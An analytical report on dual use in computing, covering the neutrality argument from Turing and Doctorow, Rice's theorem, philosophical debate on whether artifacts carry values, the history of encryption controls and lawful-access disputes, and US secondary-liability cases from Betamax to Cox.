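# Dual use in computing: whether the same capabilities can be steered toward good or harmful ends

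## The argument that computers are neutral

A technology is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Nuclear physics, for example, contributed to both radiation therapy and the atomic bomb. Computers are an extreme case, because a general-purpose computer can run any program that its memory and speed allow. Many people conclude from this that computing power favours neither good nor harmful ends and that the user is responsible for the outcome, a view known here as the neutrality argument.

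### The universal machine

The technical basis of the argument is a paper that the English mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936–7. To define a mechanical procedure precisely, Turing described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that works on a tape divided into squares. At each step the device reads the symbol on one square. A rule for that symbol and the device's current internal state determines what it prints there, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The program is a finite list of these rules. Different lists produce different machines, such as one that adds two numbers or one that prints a mark on every second square forever.

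Each of these machines does one job. In a passage that *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* reproduces, Turing then claimed that one could invent "a single machine which can be used to compute any computable sequence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes the construction, which starts by turning another machine's rules into text. The rule "in state 2, on a blank square, print symbol 1, move right and go to state 1" becomes the string DAADDCRDA, and replacing each letter with a digit gives the number 311332531. The universal machine's tape has two regions. One holds the coded rules of the machine it imitates, and the other holds a running record of that machine's tape contents, the square it is reading and its current state. The universal machine finds the rule that matches the latest entry in the record, writes the next entry and starts again. It handles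 the program as data, copying, comparing and erasing letters in both regions by the same few operations.

Modern computers keep instructions and data in memory, much as Turing's model keeps them on its tape. Turing assumed unlimited tape and time, which no physical machine has, so some computers can run larger programs than others, or run them faster. But a computer uses the same mechanism to run a payroll program as it does to run a program that guesses passwords.

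### Doctorow's wheel

Doctorow (2011), in *The Coming War on General Computation*, turned this fact into an argument about regulation. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, gave the talk to hackers at the Chaos Communication Congress in Germany. He began by saying that legislators with no expertise in a field judge a proposed rule by asking whether it will work and what else it will affect.

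Legislators learn from experience, as a rule of thumb, that a law can remove a feature from a complicated, specialised product without wrecking the product. If someone asked a parliament to ban hands-free phones in cars, legislators might agree or disagree about the evidence, but nobody would object that a car without a hands-free phone stops being a car. Parliament would refuse, however, if it were asked to do something about wheels because bank robbers use them to escape. Nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers, and wheels are too useful to risk trying.

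Doctorow argues that the rule of thumb fails for computers because legislators treat the computer like a car when it has more in common with the wheel. A spreadsheet program is data that the computer reads, not a part of the machine, and a computer that can read every other program can read that one too. A request for a computer that doesn't run spreadsheets sounds as modest as the request about phones because the program looks like a feature of the machine. But engineers do not know how to build a computer that runs every program except the unwanted ones.

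Companies sell "appliances", such as games consoles, that run only approved software. Doctorow argued that such an appliance is "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box" rather than a stripped-down computer. The hardware can still run any program, but the maker has added software that hides some processes from the owner, blocks programs without an approved digital signature and prevents the owner from stopping processes she does not want.

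Most of Doctorow's examples came from copy protection, but he expected larger disputes to follow. One concerned software-defined radio, where the program determines what the radio does, so the same hardware could serve as a baby monitor or interfere with air traffic control. When the American telecoms regulator first considered these radios, it asked for comment on whether all of them should contain locked computing hardware. Doctorow granted that some future programs would "even freak me out", but he argued that bans on programs would fail and that attempts to enforce them would leave people with machines built to disobey their owners. He illustrated the danger of hidden controls with the Lower Merion School District near Philadelphia, which had issued pupils with computers containing covert surveillance software and had photographed them thousands of times, at home and at school.

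Doctorow conflated a strong claim about engineering with a forecast that bans on programs would be "wholly ineffective". The forecast rests mainly on the analogy with copying, where one leaked copy is enough to defeat the scheme. A lock that stops nine people in ten may be useless against copying but still worth having against a rarer and much worse harm.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Doctorow's engineering claim is close to a theorem in computer science, although he did not cite it. In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's input-output behaviour has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. The theorem applies to what a program does, not to its text, so it is still easy to check whether a program contains the word "delete".

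The proof works by contradiction. Suppose someone had an infallible detector of programs that square numbers. Given any program A and any input for it, they could write a new program that runs A on that input and then, if A finishes, squares whatever number the user supplies. The new program squares numbers if and only if A finishes, so they could use the detector to determine whether A finishes. This is the halting problem, which no procedure can solve for all programs, so the detector cannot exist. The same construction works for any other non-trivial behaviour, including one that a legislature would like to ban.

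Rice's theorem rules out only a perfect filter on behaviour, so useful filters are still possible. Designers of an imperfect detector can choose whether it errs by blocking harmless programs or by passing harmful ones. A gatekeeper can accept only programs that come in a restricted form, or with an attached proof, that makes checking feasible. A machine can also avoid judging behaviour and check only whether an approved party has signed the program, which is a simple computation. Locked machines that run only signed programs are therefore feasible, as Doctorow's complaint about them implies. (Strictly, the theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory and could in principle be checked exhaustively, but it has far too many possible states for this to be practical.) These filters still have drawbacks, because they can miss threats, block legitimate work or subject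 users to whoever holds the signing keys.

Whether a program does harm often depends on circumstances outside its input-output behaviour, and this supports the neutrality argument better than the theorem does. A program that encrypts every file on a disk protects privacy when the owner runs it and enables extortion when an intruder does, but the input and output may be identical. Even an infallible detector of behaviour could not tell the two cases apart without information about whose disk it was. A bare processor has no access to that kind of information, though an AI model that receives a request in ordinary language may have some.

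### Three claims and an assumption

People who call computers neutral usually mean several things at once, and separating these claims makes the cases in later sections easier to judge. The division below is this report's own, and neither Doctorow nor the philosophers discussed here use it.

The *moral claim* is that a tool has no values of its own. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) gives the example of Noam Chomsky's reported remark that a hammer is indifferent between building a house and crushing a skull. The *inseparability claim* is that nobody can remove the harmful uses without removing good ones. The *balance claim* is that wider access to the capability does more good than harm. Doctorow's passage on wheels contains the inseparability claim and the balance claim in consecutive sentences and barely touches on the moral claim.

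The three claims are independent. A hands-free phone is as free of values as a hammer, if anything is, but a regulator can ban its use in cars without banning it elsewhere. More importantly, if nobody can remove a technology's harmful uses, and they outweigh the good ones, the sensible course may be to withhold the whole technology. Anyone who argues from neutrality to free access therefore needs the balance claim, which is the one of the three that no theorem supports.

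All three claims also assume that a human user supplies the aim. Hähnel (2024) comes close to stating this assumption in *Conceptualizing dual use*, where he writes that technologies cannot themselves be perpetrators of misuse unless humans allow it or deliberately turn them to bad purposes. The assumption is safe for a spreadsheet but less safe for software that chooses its own steps towards a goal, and Hähnel's exception for misuse that humans allow leaves room for such software.

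### Whether an artifact can carry values

Philosophers have focused mostly on the moral claim, and most who write on technology now reject it. Its main defender, Joseph Pitt, argued for it in a 2014 article titled after the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs Pitt's argument from two premises. The first is that artifacts contain values in more than a trivial sense only if people can identify those values empirically from the artifacts. The second is that people cannot do this. Pitt concludes that artifacts contain no values, or contain them only in the trivial sense that all human decisions reflect values.

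The standard test case is Langdon Winner's 1980 argument that the New York planner Robert Moses built the overpasses on Long Island's parkways unusually low so that buses, on which many Black residents depended, could not reach the beaches. Historians dispute the story, and Miller treats it as true only for the sake of argument. Pitt asked where in the drawings the racism is. Someone may point to the figure for the clearance, he argued, but the drawings are full of figures, and nothing marks that one as a human value and the depth of the roadbed as mere engineering. On the finished bridge he found bricks, stones and pavement, and he asked what colour the values were and how much they weighed.

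Miller disputes both premises. He answers the first by observing that values in artifacts often work best when few people notice them. For example, bars that divide a city bench into separate seats keep homeless people from lying down, but most passers-by see only a bench. He answers the second by proposing that we ask why a feature is there, as Winner did about the height of the overpasses. This leads to Miller's Values-Principle, which holds that an artifact may be said to embody a value if its function is value-laden, if performing that function effectively requires certain physical features, and if the presence of those features has no other reasonable justification. He also argues that such values are not trivial, because they last. Low bridges, for example, continue to block buses long after public attitudes to segregation have changed.

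Heyndels accepts Miller's conclusion but rejects much of his argument for it. The bench example shows that some values are hard to notice, but Pitt's first premise requires only that they be identifiable, even if with difficulty. Miller had also pointed to artifacts with an expressive meaning, such as danger signs. Heyndels replies that Pitt can say the meaning comes from the people who interpret the sign and that the metal itself is neutral.

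Heyndels argues that Pitt's real mistake is to treat artifacts as merely physical objects. A hammer can be a bad hammer and a car can malfunction, but a description of their mass and shape can't capture this, because it depends on what they are for. Researchers identify such functions empirically. Historians recover designers' intentions from archives, and sociologists find functions that nobody intended. Because intentions can be judged morally, Heyndels holds that an artifact embodies a moral value when its original purpose is good or bad and most of its actual uses deserve the same verdict. His clear cases are the gas chambers of the Holocaust and the sea dikes of the Netherlands. He also allows for unintended cases, such as a Hewlett-Packard camera that in 2009 followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's.

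Heyndels seems right about the bench, but his criticism does little to weaken the Values-Principle, since asking why a feature exists is a way of identifying its function. Both authors argue against a strong thesis, that artifacts *cannot* embody moral values, and a single counterexample is enough to refute it. Even then, many artifacts might still be neutral, possibly including the computer.

A surveillance program needs a general-purpose processor's adding circuits, memory and ability to branch from one instruction to another, but so do accounting, weather forecasting and nearly everything else people do with computers. Each feature has other reasonable justifications, so the last condition of the Values-Principle fails for any particular value someone might attribute to the processor. This does not prove the processor neutral, because Miller offers the principle as a sufficient condition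 and not a necessary one. But Heyndels's test gives a similar result, because the processor's intended function is to run programs and its actual uses are too mixed to share a moral character. The moral claim therefore holds up rather well for the bare processor.

The neutrality argument is weaker for more specialised hardware. Miller discusses reports that Apple's iPhone XS detected when its owner was taking a selfie and smoothed away wrinkles and blemishes, with the help of a custom image processor. Apple disclosed too little for outsiders to be sure, so his argument is conditional. If some capability of the chip has no useful purpose except to enhance selfies, then the chip embodies social and aesthetic values, because the function favours a certain ideal of appearance, the circuit is necessary to perform it effectively, and nothing else explains why the circuit is there. If the same circuit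 also sharpened medical images, the conclusion would no longer follow. A circuit that refuses unsigned programs, as in Doctorow's appliance, is an intermediate case. It may protect the owner from malicious software or the maker from competition, and deciding which justifies it requires evidence about the company as well as the chip.

Pitt also had a practical worry that people who find values in machines will blame the machines for their own actions. Miller answers that people can also use neutrality to avoid blame, as arms dealers do. He cites Albert Speer, the Nazi armaments minister, who later wrote that he had exploited the technician's "often blind devotion to his task". Heyndels holds humans responsible in every case, because an artifact's values come from what its makers intended or culpably failed to notice. On either view, showing that a processor is free of values does not excuse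 someone who supplies it knowing what the buyer plans to do with it.

### Universality as an accusation

Doctorow treated universality as the reason to leave computers alone. In *AI isn't a dual-use technology, it is inherently violent* (2026), Bächle and Bareis drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. They concede that digital technologies can serve medicine, research and education, and that drones may carry medical supplies to remote places as well as explosives, but they hold that networked and AI-enabled systems have a particularly violent potential. One reason they give is that such systems serve many purposes, not all of them predictable, and that weapons already use these open-ended functions. Another is autonomy, because software can split an act of violence into automated steps of identifying, tracking and engaging an enemy, none of which requires a person.

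The best answer to the first reason is that the same reasoning would make a general system inherently medical, since people can also turn it to medical purposes nobody foresaw. The fact that people can find unforeseen violent uses for a system shows only that violence is possible. To call the system inherently violent, one would need to show that its design makes sense only for violence, or that its violent uses are easier or have greater effects than its other uses. A translation system meets neither requirement merely by being adaptable. The first reason still supports a version of the inseparability claim, that no one can design a general system to exclude military uses. It also raises a fair doubt about the balance claim, since nobody can add up uses that nobody has foreseen.

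The point about autonomy is harder to answer, and symmetry does not settle it, because it concerns the assumption that a human user supplies the aim. A commander who orders an automated attack still supplies a broad aim, but the fewer decisions people make in carrying it out, the less that assumption explains about who or what selected the victim.

### Two senses of dual use, and some terms

Bächle and Bareis's title draws on an ambiguity in "dual use". The term comes from export control, where it means suitability for both civilian and military purposes. The European Union's 2021 regulation defines dual-use items this way, expressly includes software and technology, and adds items that can help in making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In research ethics and ordinary speech, the term more often means that the same thing can serve good or harmful ends. Hähnel sorts existing definitions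 into four types, two based on the civilian-military distinction and two on good and bad purposes. He considers the legal definition the most precise, but notes that it specifies which items count and doesn't explain what they have in common.

The distinction between military and civilian uses does not always match the one between harmful and good uses. An army that uses a computer to plan the evacuation of wounded civilians is making military use of it, but few would call that use harmful. A fraudster who uses the same model of computer to empty pensioners' accounts is making a civilian use of it that is harmful. Below, "dual use" refers broadly to good and harmful ends, except where the subject is export law.

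Hähnel also distinguishes three views of what makes an item dual-use. Determinists say it is the item's intrinsic properties. Intentionalists say it is the user's purpose, so almost any object can qualify. The moral claim is an intentionalist position. Social contextualists, with whom Hähnel mostly sides, say it is how a society adopts the item, including who has access to it, for what purpose, and who is worse off as a result. An advantage of this last view is that it directs attention to things people can change without redesigning the item, such as who receives it.

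A *capability* is what a system can do, as distinct from what people use it for and what it tends to do. For example, people can use the capability to find flaws in software either to repair the flaws or to break in through them. *Misuse* is the intentional use of a system to cause harm. It does not include accidents or harm that a system causes when nobody wanted it, so a measure that stops every malicious user may do nothing about either.

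The *offence-defence balance* describes whether a technology makes attack or defence relatively easier. It is narrower than the balance claim, which counts every benefit and harm, including benefits unrelated to security. It can also shift while the technology stays the same. A program that finds software flaws favours defenders if they run it first and repair what it finds, but it favours attackers if repairs take months and they get a copy in the meantime.

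## Encryption and the attempts to limit it

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. It is the clearest test of the claim that good and harmful uses of a capability are inseparable, because a cipher performs the same arithmetic on a bank's payment order as on a blackmailer's letter. The Advanced Encryption Standard, which protects most web traffic, cuts a message into blocks of 16 bytes. It replaces each byte with another from a fixed table, shuffles and mixes the bytes, and combines them with part of the key. With a 128-bit key it does this ten times, and the recipient reverses the steps to read the message.

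Governments could not make a cipher that protected everyone except criminals, so they sought to keep their own access to encrypted data. They tried limiting the strength of exported keys, then storing spare copies of keys, and then requiring companies to hand over readable data.

### Weakened keys for export

The United States put encryption on its list of munitions in 1954, when nearly all the buyers were military. By the 1990s banks and software companies needed it too. In 1992 the industry reached a deal with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The deal let companies export certain ciphers with little delay if the key was no longer than 40 bits.

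A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tests a billion keys a second can try them all in about 18 minutes. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same computer would need a little over two years for a 56-bit key and about 10^22 years for a 128-bit key. Even a million computers, each a million times faster, would need about ten billion years for the 128-bit key.

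Computers of the early 1990s were much slower than this, but people could divide a search among many of them. Keys short enough for the NSA to break could soon be broken by other people too. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke the 40-bit encryption on a web session in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

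The rule also weakened the security of Americans, whom it was not meant to affect. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, released an American edition with 128-bit keys and an international edition that revealed 88 of the 128 bits, leaving only 40 secret. The American edition was hard enough to get that most people, even in the United States, used the international one.

### The Clipper chip

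In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a different arrangement, called key escrow, in which the public would get strong encryption and the government would hold copies of the keys. The proposal relied on the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit cipher. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip used its permanent key to encrypt the temporary key for that call, and sent the result with its serial number. Police with legal authority could read the serial number, obtain both halves of the permanent key, recover the temporary key and listen to the call.

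In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the strong cipher and defeat the escrow. A receiving chip checked that the data meant for the police was present, but the check value was only 16 bits long. A user could try random data until something passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and the police would recover nothing useful from the result.

A longer check value might have fixed that flaw, but few people wanted the chip. Buying it was voluntary, so criminals could choose another product, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone when the US government held the key. For escrow to work, the government would have had to ban the alternatives. People around the world could already download strong encryption software such as PGP, which the American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released in 1991. The government had given up on Clipper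 by 1996.

### The American retreat

Meanwhile, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court. He sued in 1995 after the State Department told him that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The government did not restrict hash functions, which reduce a file to a short fingerprint so that people can check whether anyone has altered it. Snuffle used a small amount of extra code to turn a hash function into a cipher, which the government did restrict.

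In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge held in 1996 that source code is speech, and later that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. An appeals panel agreed 2–1 in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. The case put pressure on the government but left no binding appellate precedent.

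Commercial pressure probably mattered at least as much, because foreign companies were selling strong encryption that American ones could not. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, which also covers advanced computer hardware. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. The government dropped that condition in 1999. In 2000 it allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length after a review, and lifted most restrictions on source code that was already public. Some controls remain, notably on military products and on exports to embargoed countries.

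### The delayed cost

After the rules were relaxed, the weak ciphers remained in software already in use. When a browser connects to a website, the two agree on a cipher that both support. Many website operators had kept export-grade ciphers available for old international browsers and left them on long after anyone needed them.

In March 2015 a team that included researchers from the French institute INRIA and Microsoft Research announced a flaw called FREAK. With some browsers, an attacker who controlled part of the network between a user and a website could force the connection to use an export-grade public key, which the export rules had limited to 512 bits. Attackers break keys of this type by factoring a large number rather than by trying every value, and by 2015 anyone could break a 512-bit key in hours on rented computers. Scans by researchers at the University of Michigan found that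 about 5 million of 14 million websites with trusted certificates (36.7 per cent) were vulnerable, including the NSA's public website.

Two months later, Adrian, Bhargavan, Durumeric and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, described Logjam, a related weakness in a different way of agreeing on keys. The fault was in the protocol itself, not only in particular browsers. They found that 8.4 per cent of the encrypted websites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable. Most of these used the same 512-bit number, so an attacker could do about a week of computation once and then break each connection in about a minute.

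These figures count websites that an attacker could have exploited, and neither team reported finding large-scale theft. Website operators and software developers share the blame, since they could have removed the export options years earlier. But the options existed because of the export rules, and the government could not recall the options when it changed its policy. The people at risk in 2015 were mostly ordinary users, including Americans, rather than the rules' intended foreign targets.

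### The argument over police access

By then the dispute had moved to required access, meaning laws that oblige companies to give police readable data. Companies could often do this while they held their customers' keys. But around 2014, Apple and Google redesigned their phones so that the companies could not unlock them without the owner's passcode. Messaging companies also adopted end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so a company that receives a warrant for the messages cannot provide them in readable form.

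Police say encryption puts evidence out of reach even when a judge has approved the search. The Manhattan district attorney reported in 2015 that his office had been unable to carry out about 111 warrants for iPhones in roughly a year. National figures are less reliable. The FBI said it had failed to open nearly 7,800 devices in the 2017 financial year, but in 2018 it admitted it had overcounted, and press reports put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000. That is still a lot of investigations, although a locked phone does not always contain decisive evidence.

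Child protection is the strongest case for access. Companies find known images of abuse by computing a fingerprint of each uploaded picture and comparing it with a database. They cannot do this if they receive only encrypted data. A match can lead police to an offender or to a child who is still in danger. When the EU's legal basis for this scanning was about to expire in March 2026, the Cypriot presidency of the EU Council warned that a lapse could hinder the rescue of victims, as The Brussels Times reported in *End of 'Chat Control'?* (2026).

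*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson, Steven Bellovin and twelve other computer scientists and security experts, is the best-known reply from engineers. It argues that requiring police access would force developers to abandon good security practice. Many systems delete the key to a conversation when it ends, so that a thief who breaks in later cannot read old messages, but a system built for police access has to keep some way of recovering that key. Access would also make systems more complicated and therefore more prone to flaws, and whoever held the recovery keys would become a target for criminals and foreign intelligence services.

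This last concern had a precedent. In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister, through wiretapping functions built into Vodafone's Greek network for lawful interception by police. Abelson and his co-authors also asked which governments would get access, since a company that builds access for Britain or the United States will find it harder to refuse China.

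Safe access may still be possible. Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed in 2018 that phone makers store the keys that unlock phones in a vault and use them only on phones that police physically hold. An unlocked phone would then stop working normally, so police could not search it secretly. Ozzie pointed out that companies already guard the keys they use to sign software updates, which a thief could use to do enormous damage. Critics answered that staff rarely use signing keys, whereas police would send unlocking requests every day, each a chance for error or bribery. Mass surveillance would be much harder under this proposal than with a general key to messages, but the proposal would not help companies find abuse images in encrypted chats.

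### Britain's order to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act allows the Home Secretary to issue a technical capability notice, a secret order requiring a company to maintain the ability to assist with surveillance. Computer Weekly explained in *Apple's appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK's encryption 'backdoor'* that the notice does not authorise surveillance by itself. The Home Secretary must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner must approve it.

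The dispute with Apple concerns data stored in iCloud. Under the standard setting, Apple keeps a copy of each customer's keys, so it can restore a customer's data after the loss of a phone and decrypt the data for police. Under an optional setting called Advanced Data Protection, Apple keeps no copy. Police access is feasible, since Apple provides it under the standard setting, but Apple can't provide it under the optional setting and still promise that only the customer can read the data.

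In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Britain had ordered Apple to make data under the optional setting accessible. Apple withdrew the setting from Britain and said it had "never built a backdoor or master key" and never would, according to Computer Weekly's *Court rejects Home Office bid for blanket secrecy in hearings*. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* noted that a court filing later that year described an order covering iCloud users anywhere in the world. Apple has since brought a second complaint, which the campaign group Liberty (2026) made public in August 2026.

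For more than a year the government refused to confirm that it had issued any notice. On 19 November 2026, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected the government's argument that confirmation would damage national security, but did not decide whether the notice is lawful. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reported that a final hearing was expected in 2027 and that British customers still could not use Advanced Data Protection. So far the measure has lowered the security available to every iCloud customer in Britain, including the great majority whom police have no wish to investigate.

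### Scanning messages in the European Union

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to scan for images of child abuse and for grooming (an adult approaching a child for sexual purposes). Critics call the plan "Chat Control". According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, the European Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, and the Danish presidency of the Council proposed dropping compulsory scanning in October 2025. Negotiators have since argued mainly over voluntary scanning by companies.

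For encrypted services the practical option is client-side scanning, in which software on the phone examines a picture before encrypting it. This does not weaken the cipher, but it lets someone other than the recipient learn about the message, which the cipher was meant to prevent. Doctorow's complaint about appliances is similar, since the owner's phone would run software that serves another party. Supporters reply that a fingerprint match reveals nothing about innocent pictures. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection charity, calls the matching of known images effective and privacy-preserving.

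That defence is weaker for new images and grooming, where software has no fingerprint to match and must estimate what a picture or conversation contains. Even if the software wrongly flagged only one innocent picture in 100,000, staff at a service carrying a billion pictures a day would have about 10,000 false alarms to review daily, each involving someone's private picture.

Temporary rules that the EU adopted in July 2026 allow voluntary scanning until April 2028 but exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* (Bluewin) reported that they also rule out client-side scanning. The permanent rules are unsettled. The Parliament wants searches to target particular suspects and require a judge's approval (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*), while many member states want broad voluntary scanning. In the negotiations, Spain cited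 more than 1,000 abuse videos that civil-society groups had found on TikTok. But TikTok does not encrypt posted videos end to end, so the example supports scanning ordinary platforms but offers little support for scanning encrypted chats.

For months negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages alone. Then, on 1 December 2026, the French outlet Contexte published a leaked document on the latest positions. In *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, Reuter (2026) reported a warning from the German Bar Association that the Irish presidency now proposed to delete the voluntary scheme's explicit protection for encrypted messages, which could open the way to client-side scanning. The negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, but Reuter considered an agreement by then far from certain.

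### Canada's Bill C-22

Canada's Bill C-22, introduced in March 2026, would require electronic service providers to be able to give police and intelligence officers access to data. The government says the bill does not require backdoors, because a provider may decline any requirement that would introduce a "systemic vulnerability". How much this safeguard protects therefore depends largely on what counts as systemic. *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part III: Backdoors by Another Name* (Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt, 2026) examines the safeguard's limits.

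The public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, called the bill a balance that leaves a "minor opening" in extenuating circumstances. Neither police nor industry accepts that description. *Is Compromise on Encryption Possible?* (Geist, 2026) reports that police say the encryption provisions add little to what they can already obtain, while nearly two dozen technology companies and industry groups say that even a partial weakening puts every user at risk. Both complaints could be correct, because access too limited to satisfy investigators may still be enough for an intruder to exploit.

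Canada's House of Commons passed Bill C-22 in June, and a Senate committee was still examining it on 7 November. The encrypted messaging service Signal has said that it would leave Canada rather than comply, according to *The Lawful Access Two-Headed Surveillance Monster* (Geist, 2026). A researcher at Citizen Lab, a digital-security group at the University of Toronto, has argued that AI-driven cyber threats have grown significantly since June and make built-in weaknesses more dangerous (*Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22*, 2026).

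### How far the lesson extends

Encryption supports a strong version of the inseparability claim. Governments have weakened it and companies have kept spare keys, but nobody has shown how to give every lawful investigator access while reliably keeping everyone else out. The evidence for the balance claim is weaker. Nobody has compared the number of crimes encryption prevents with the number it helps conceal, and its benefits and harms fall on different people, such as bank customers and children whose abusers it hides. There is still a good case for leaving encryption strong, because so many people depend on it and police have other sources of evidence, such as informants, records of who contacted whom, and flaws in particular phones. In 2016, when Apple fought a court order to help open a dead terrorist's iPhone, the FBI paid an outside firm to unlock it.

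Much of the case against limiting encryption depends on the fact that encryption mainly protects people. It can hide a crime, and extortionists use it to lock their victims' files, but they first have to break into the computer, using other software that finds and exploits flaws. Weakening a cipher exposes everyone who relies on it, whereas withholding an attack tool from strangers leaves other people's defences as they were, except that defenders can't use the tool for testing. Strong encryption was also available worldwide before most of the restrictions took effect, so they fell mainly on people who obeyed the law. A government or company that controls a capability few others can build may have a better chance of keeping it from criminals, at least for a while.

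## The legal test for tools with lawful and unlawful uses

Attempts to limit encryption changed what the tool could do, but courts have more often left the tool alone and considered whether its maker should be liable for what customers do with it. Liability for someone else's wrong is called secondary liability. The leading American cases concern copyright, because copyright owners cannot easily sue millions of people who copy at home and prefer to sue the company that supplied the tool.

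### The video recorder

Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 over its Betamax home video recorder, arguing that some owners were unlawfully recording the studios' films and programmes and that Sony was responsible because it marketed the machine. The studios sought nothing from the owners.

Both sides surveyed owners in 1978 and found that most used the machine for "time-shifting", or recording a programme, watching it once later and then erasing it. In the studios' own survey, 75.4 per cent of owners did this at least half the time. Many had also built up libraries of tapes. An appeals court held Sony liable, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios* (1984).

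The Copyright Act did not mention liability for other people's infringement, so the Court borrowed a rule from patent law. Someone who sells a part made especially for infringing a patent is liable, but someone who sells an ordinary article of commerce with substantial lawful uses is not. By analogy, a company may sell copying equipment if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Time-shifting qualified because many copyright owners did not object to it, and because the Court considered it fair use even when they did object.

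The Court was worried about others with an interest in the machine, because the two studios owned well under 10 per cent of television programming and a ruling in their favour would have given them control over a device that people used to record the rest. The justices also noted that Sony's only contact with its customers was at the point of sale. They contrasted this with earlier cases in which dance-hall owners were liable for the bands they hired, while landlords who only collected a fixed rent were not.

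According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal treatise, *Sony Corp. of Am. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* has protected the makers of photocopiers, personal computers and network routers. The decision protects general tools so well because it doesn't compare their good uses with their bad ones. In effect, the Court presumed the balance claim for any product with a substantial lawful use. That presumption is sensible when the harm is an unauthorised tape of a film, but a product with a substantial lawful use would pass the same test even if it occasionally helped someone kill thousands of people.

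### File-sharing software

Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. The programs had lawful uses, such as sharing Shakespeare or songs that musicians had released for free, and two lower courts ruled for the companies. In *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously set that judgment aside. It held that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the device also has lawful uses.

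Users infringed copyright on an enormous scale. A statistician working for the film studios found that nearly 90 per cent of the files available on one network were copyrighted, and people had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software. The Court relied instead on evidence of the companies' intent, which the copy of the opinion at FindLaw describes in detail. Both companies pursued former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that copyright owners had sued. In one proposed advertisement, StreamCast reminded them that Napster would soon charge a fee, if the courts did not shut it down first, and asked how they would get around it. Neither company tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both sold advertising, so they earned more as people copied more.

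The Court said that the advertising income would not have proved unlawful intent by itself. According to the summary of the case in the *Supreme Court Reporter*, neither would knowledge of infringement or routine acts such as offering technical support and product updates. Two companies could therefore distribute identical software and only one be liable. Under the *Grokster* test, liability depends on the seller's purpose, much as Hähnel's intentionalists look to the user's purpose to decide whether an item is dual-use. The test's weakness is that a company can profit from infringers and still escape liability if it is careful never to encourage infringement.

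### What an internet provider knows

Record companies tried to close that gap by suing Cox, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers. Over roughly two years, their contractor sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to infringe copyright. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. An appeals court ordered the damages to be reassessed but upheld the finding of contributory infringement, reasoning that supplying a product while knowing that the recipient would infringe was enough.

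On 25 March 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that conclusion. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing either that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. A provider is not liable merely because it knew of infringement and did too little about it.

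Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was too narrow. She would also have allowed liability for aiding and abetting, where a court can sometimes infer intent from specific knowledge. For example, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, may be liable even without wanting anyone shot. Cox knew much less, because a notice identified only a connection, which might serve a household, a coffee shop or a whole university residence, and Cox could not tell who had infringed. She objected that the majority's rule would let a provider sell a connection, without liability, to a customer who said that a rival provider had cut him off for piracy.

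### Building the rule into machines

In the Betamax case, the studios asked the court to ban sales of the machines or, failing that, to order that they be made unable to record copyrighted broadcasts. They got neither, but film and music companies later built similar restrictions into their own products. Film companies, for example, scrambled the films on DVDs so that only licensed players could show them. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 made it illegal to bypass such locks or to sell tools designed mainly for bypassing them.

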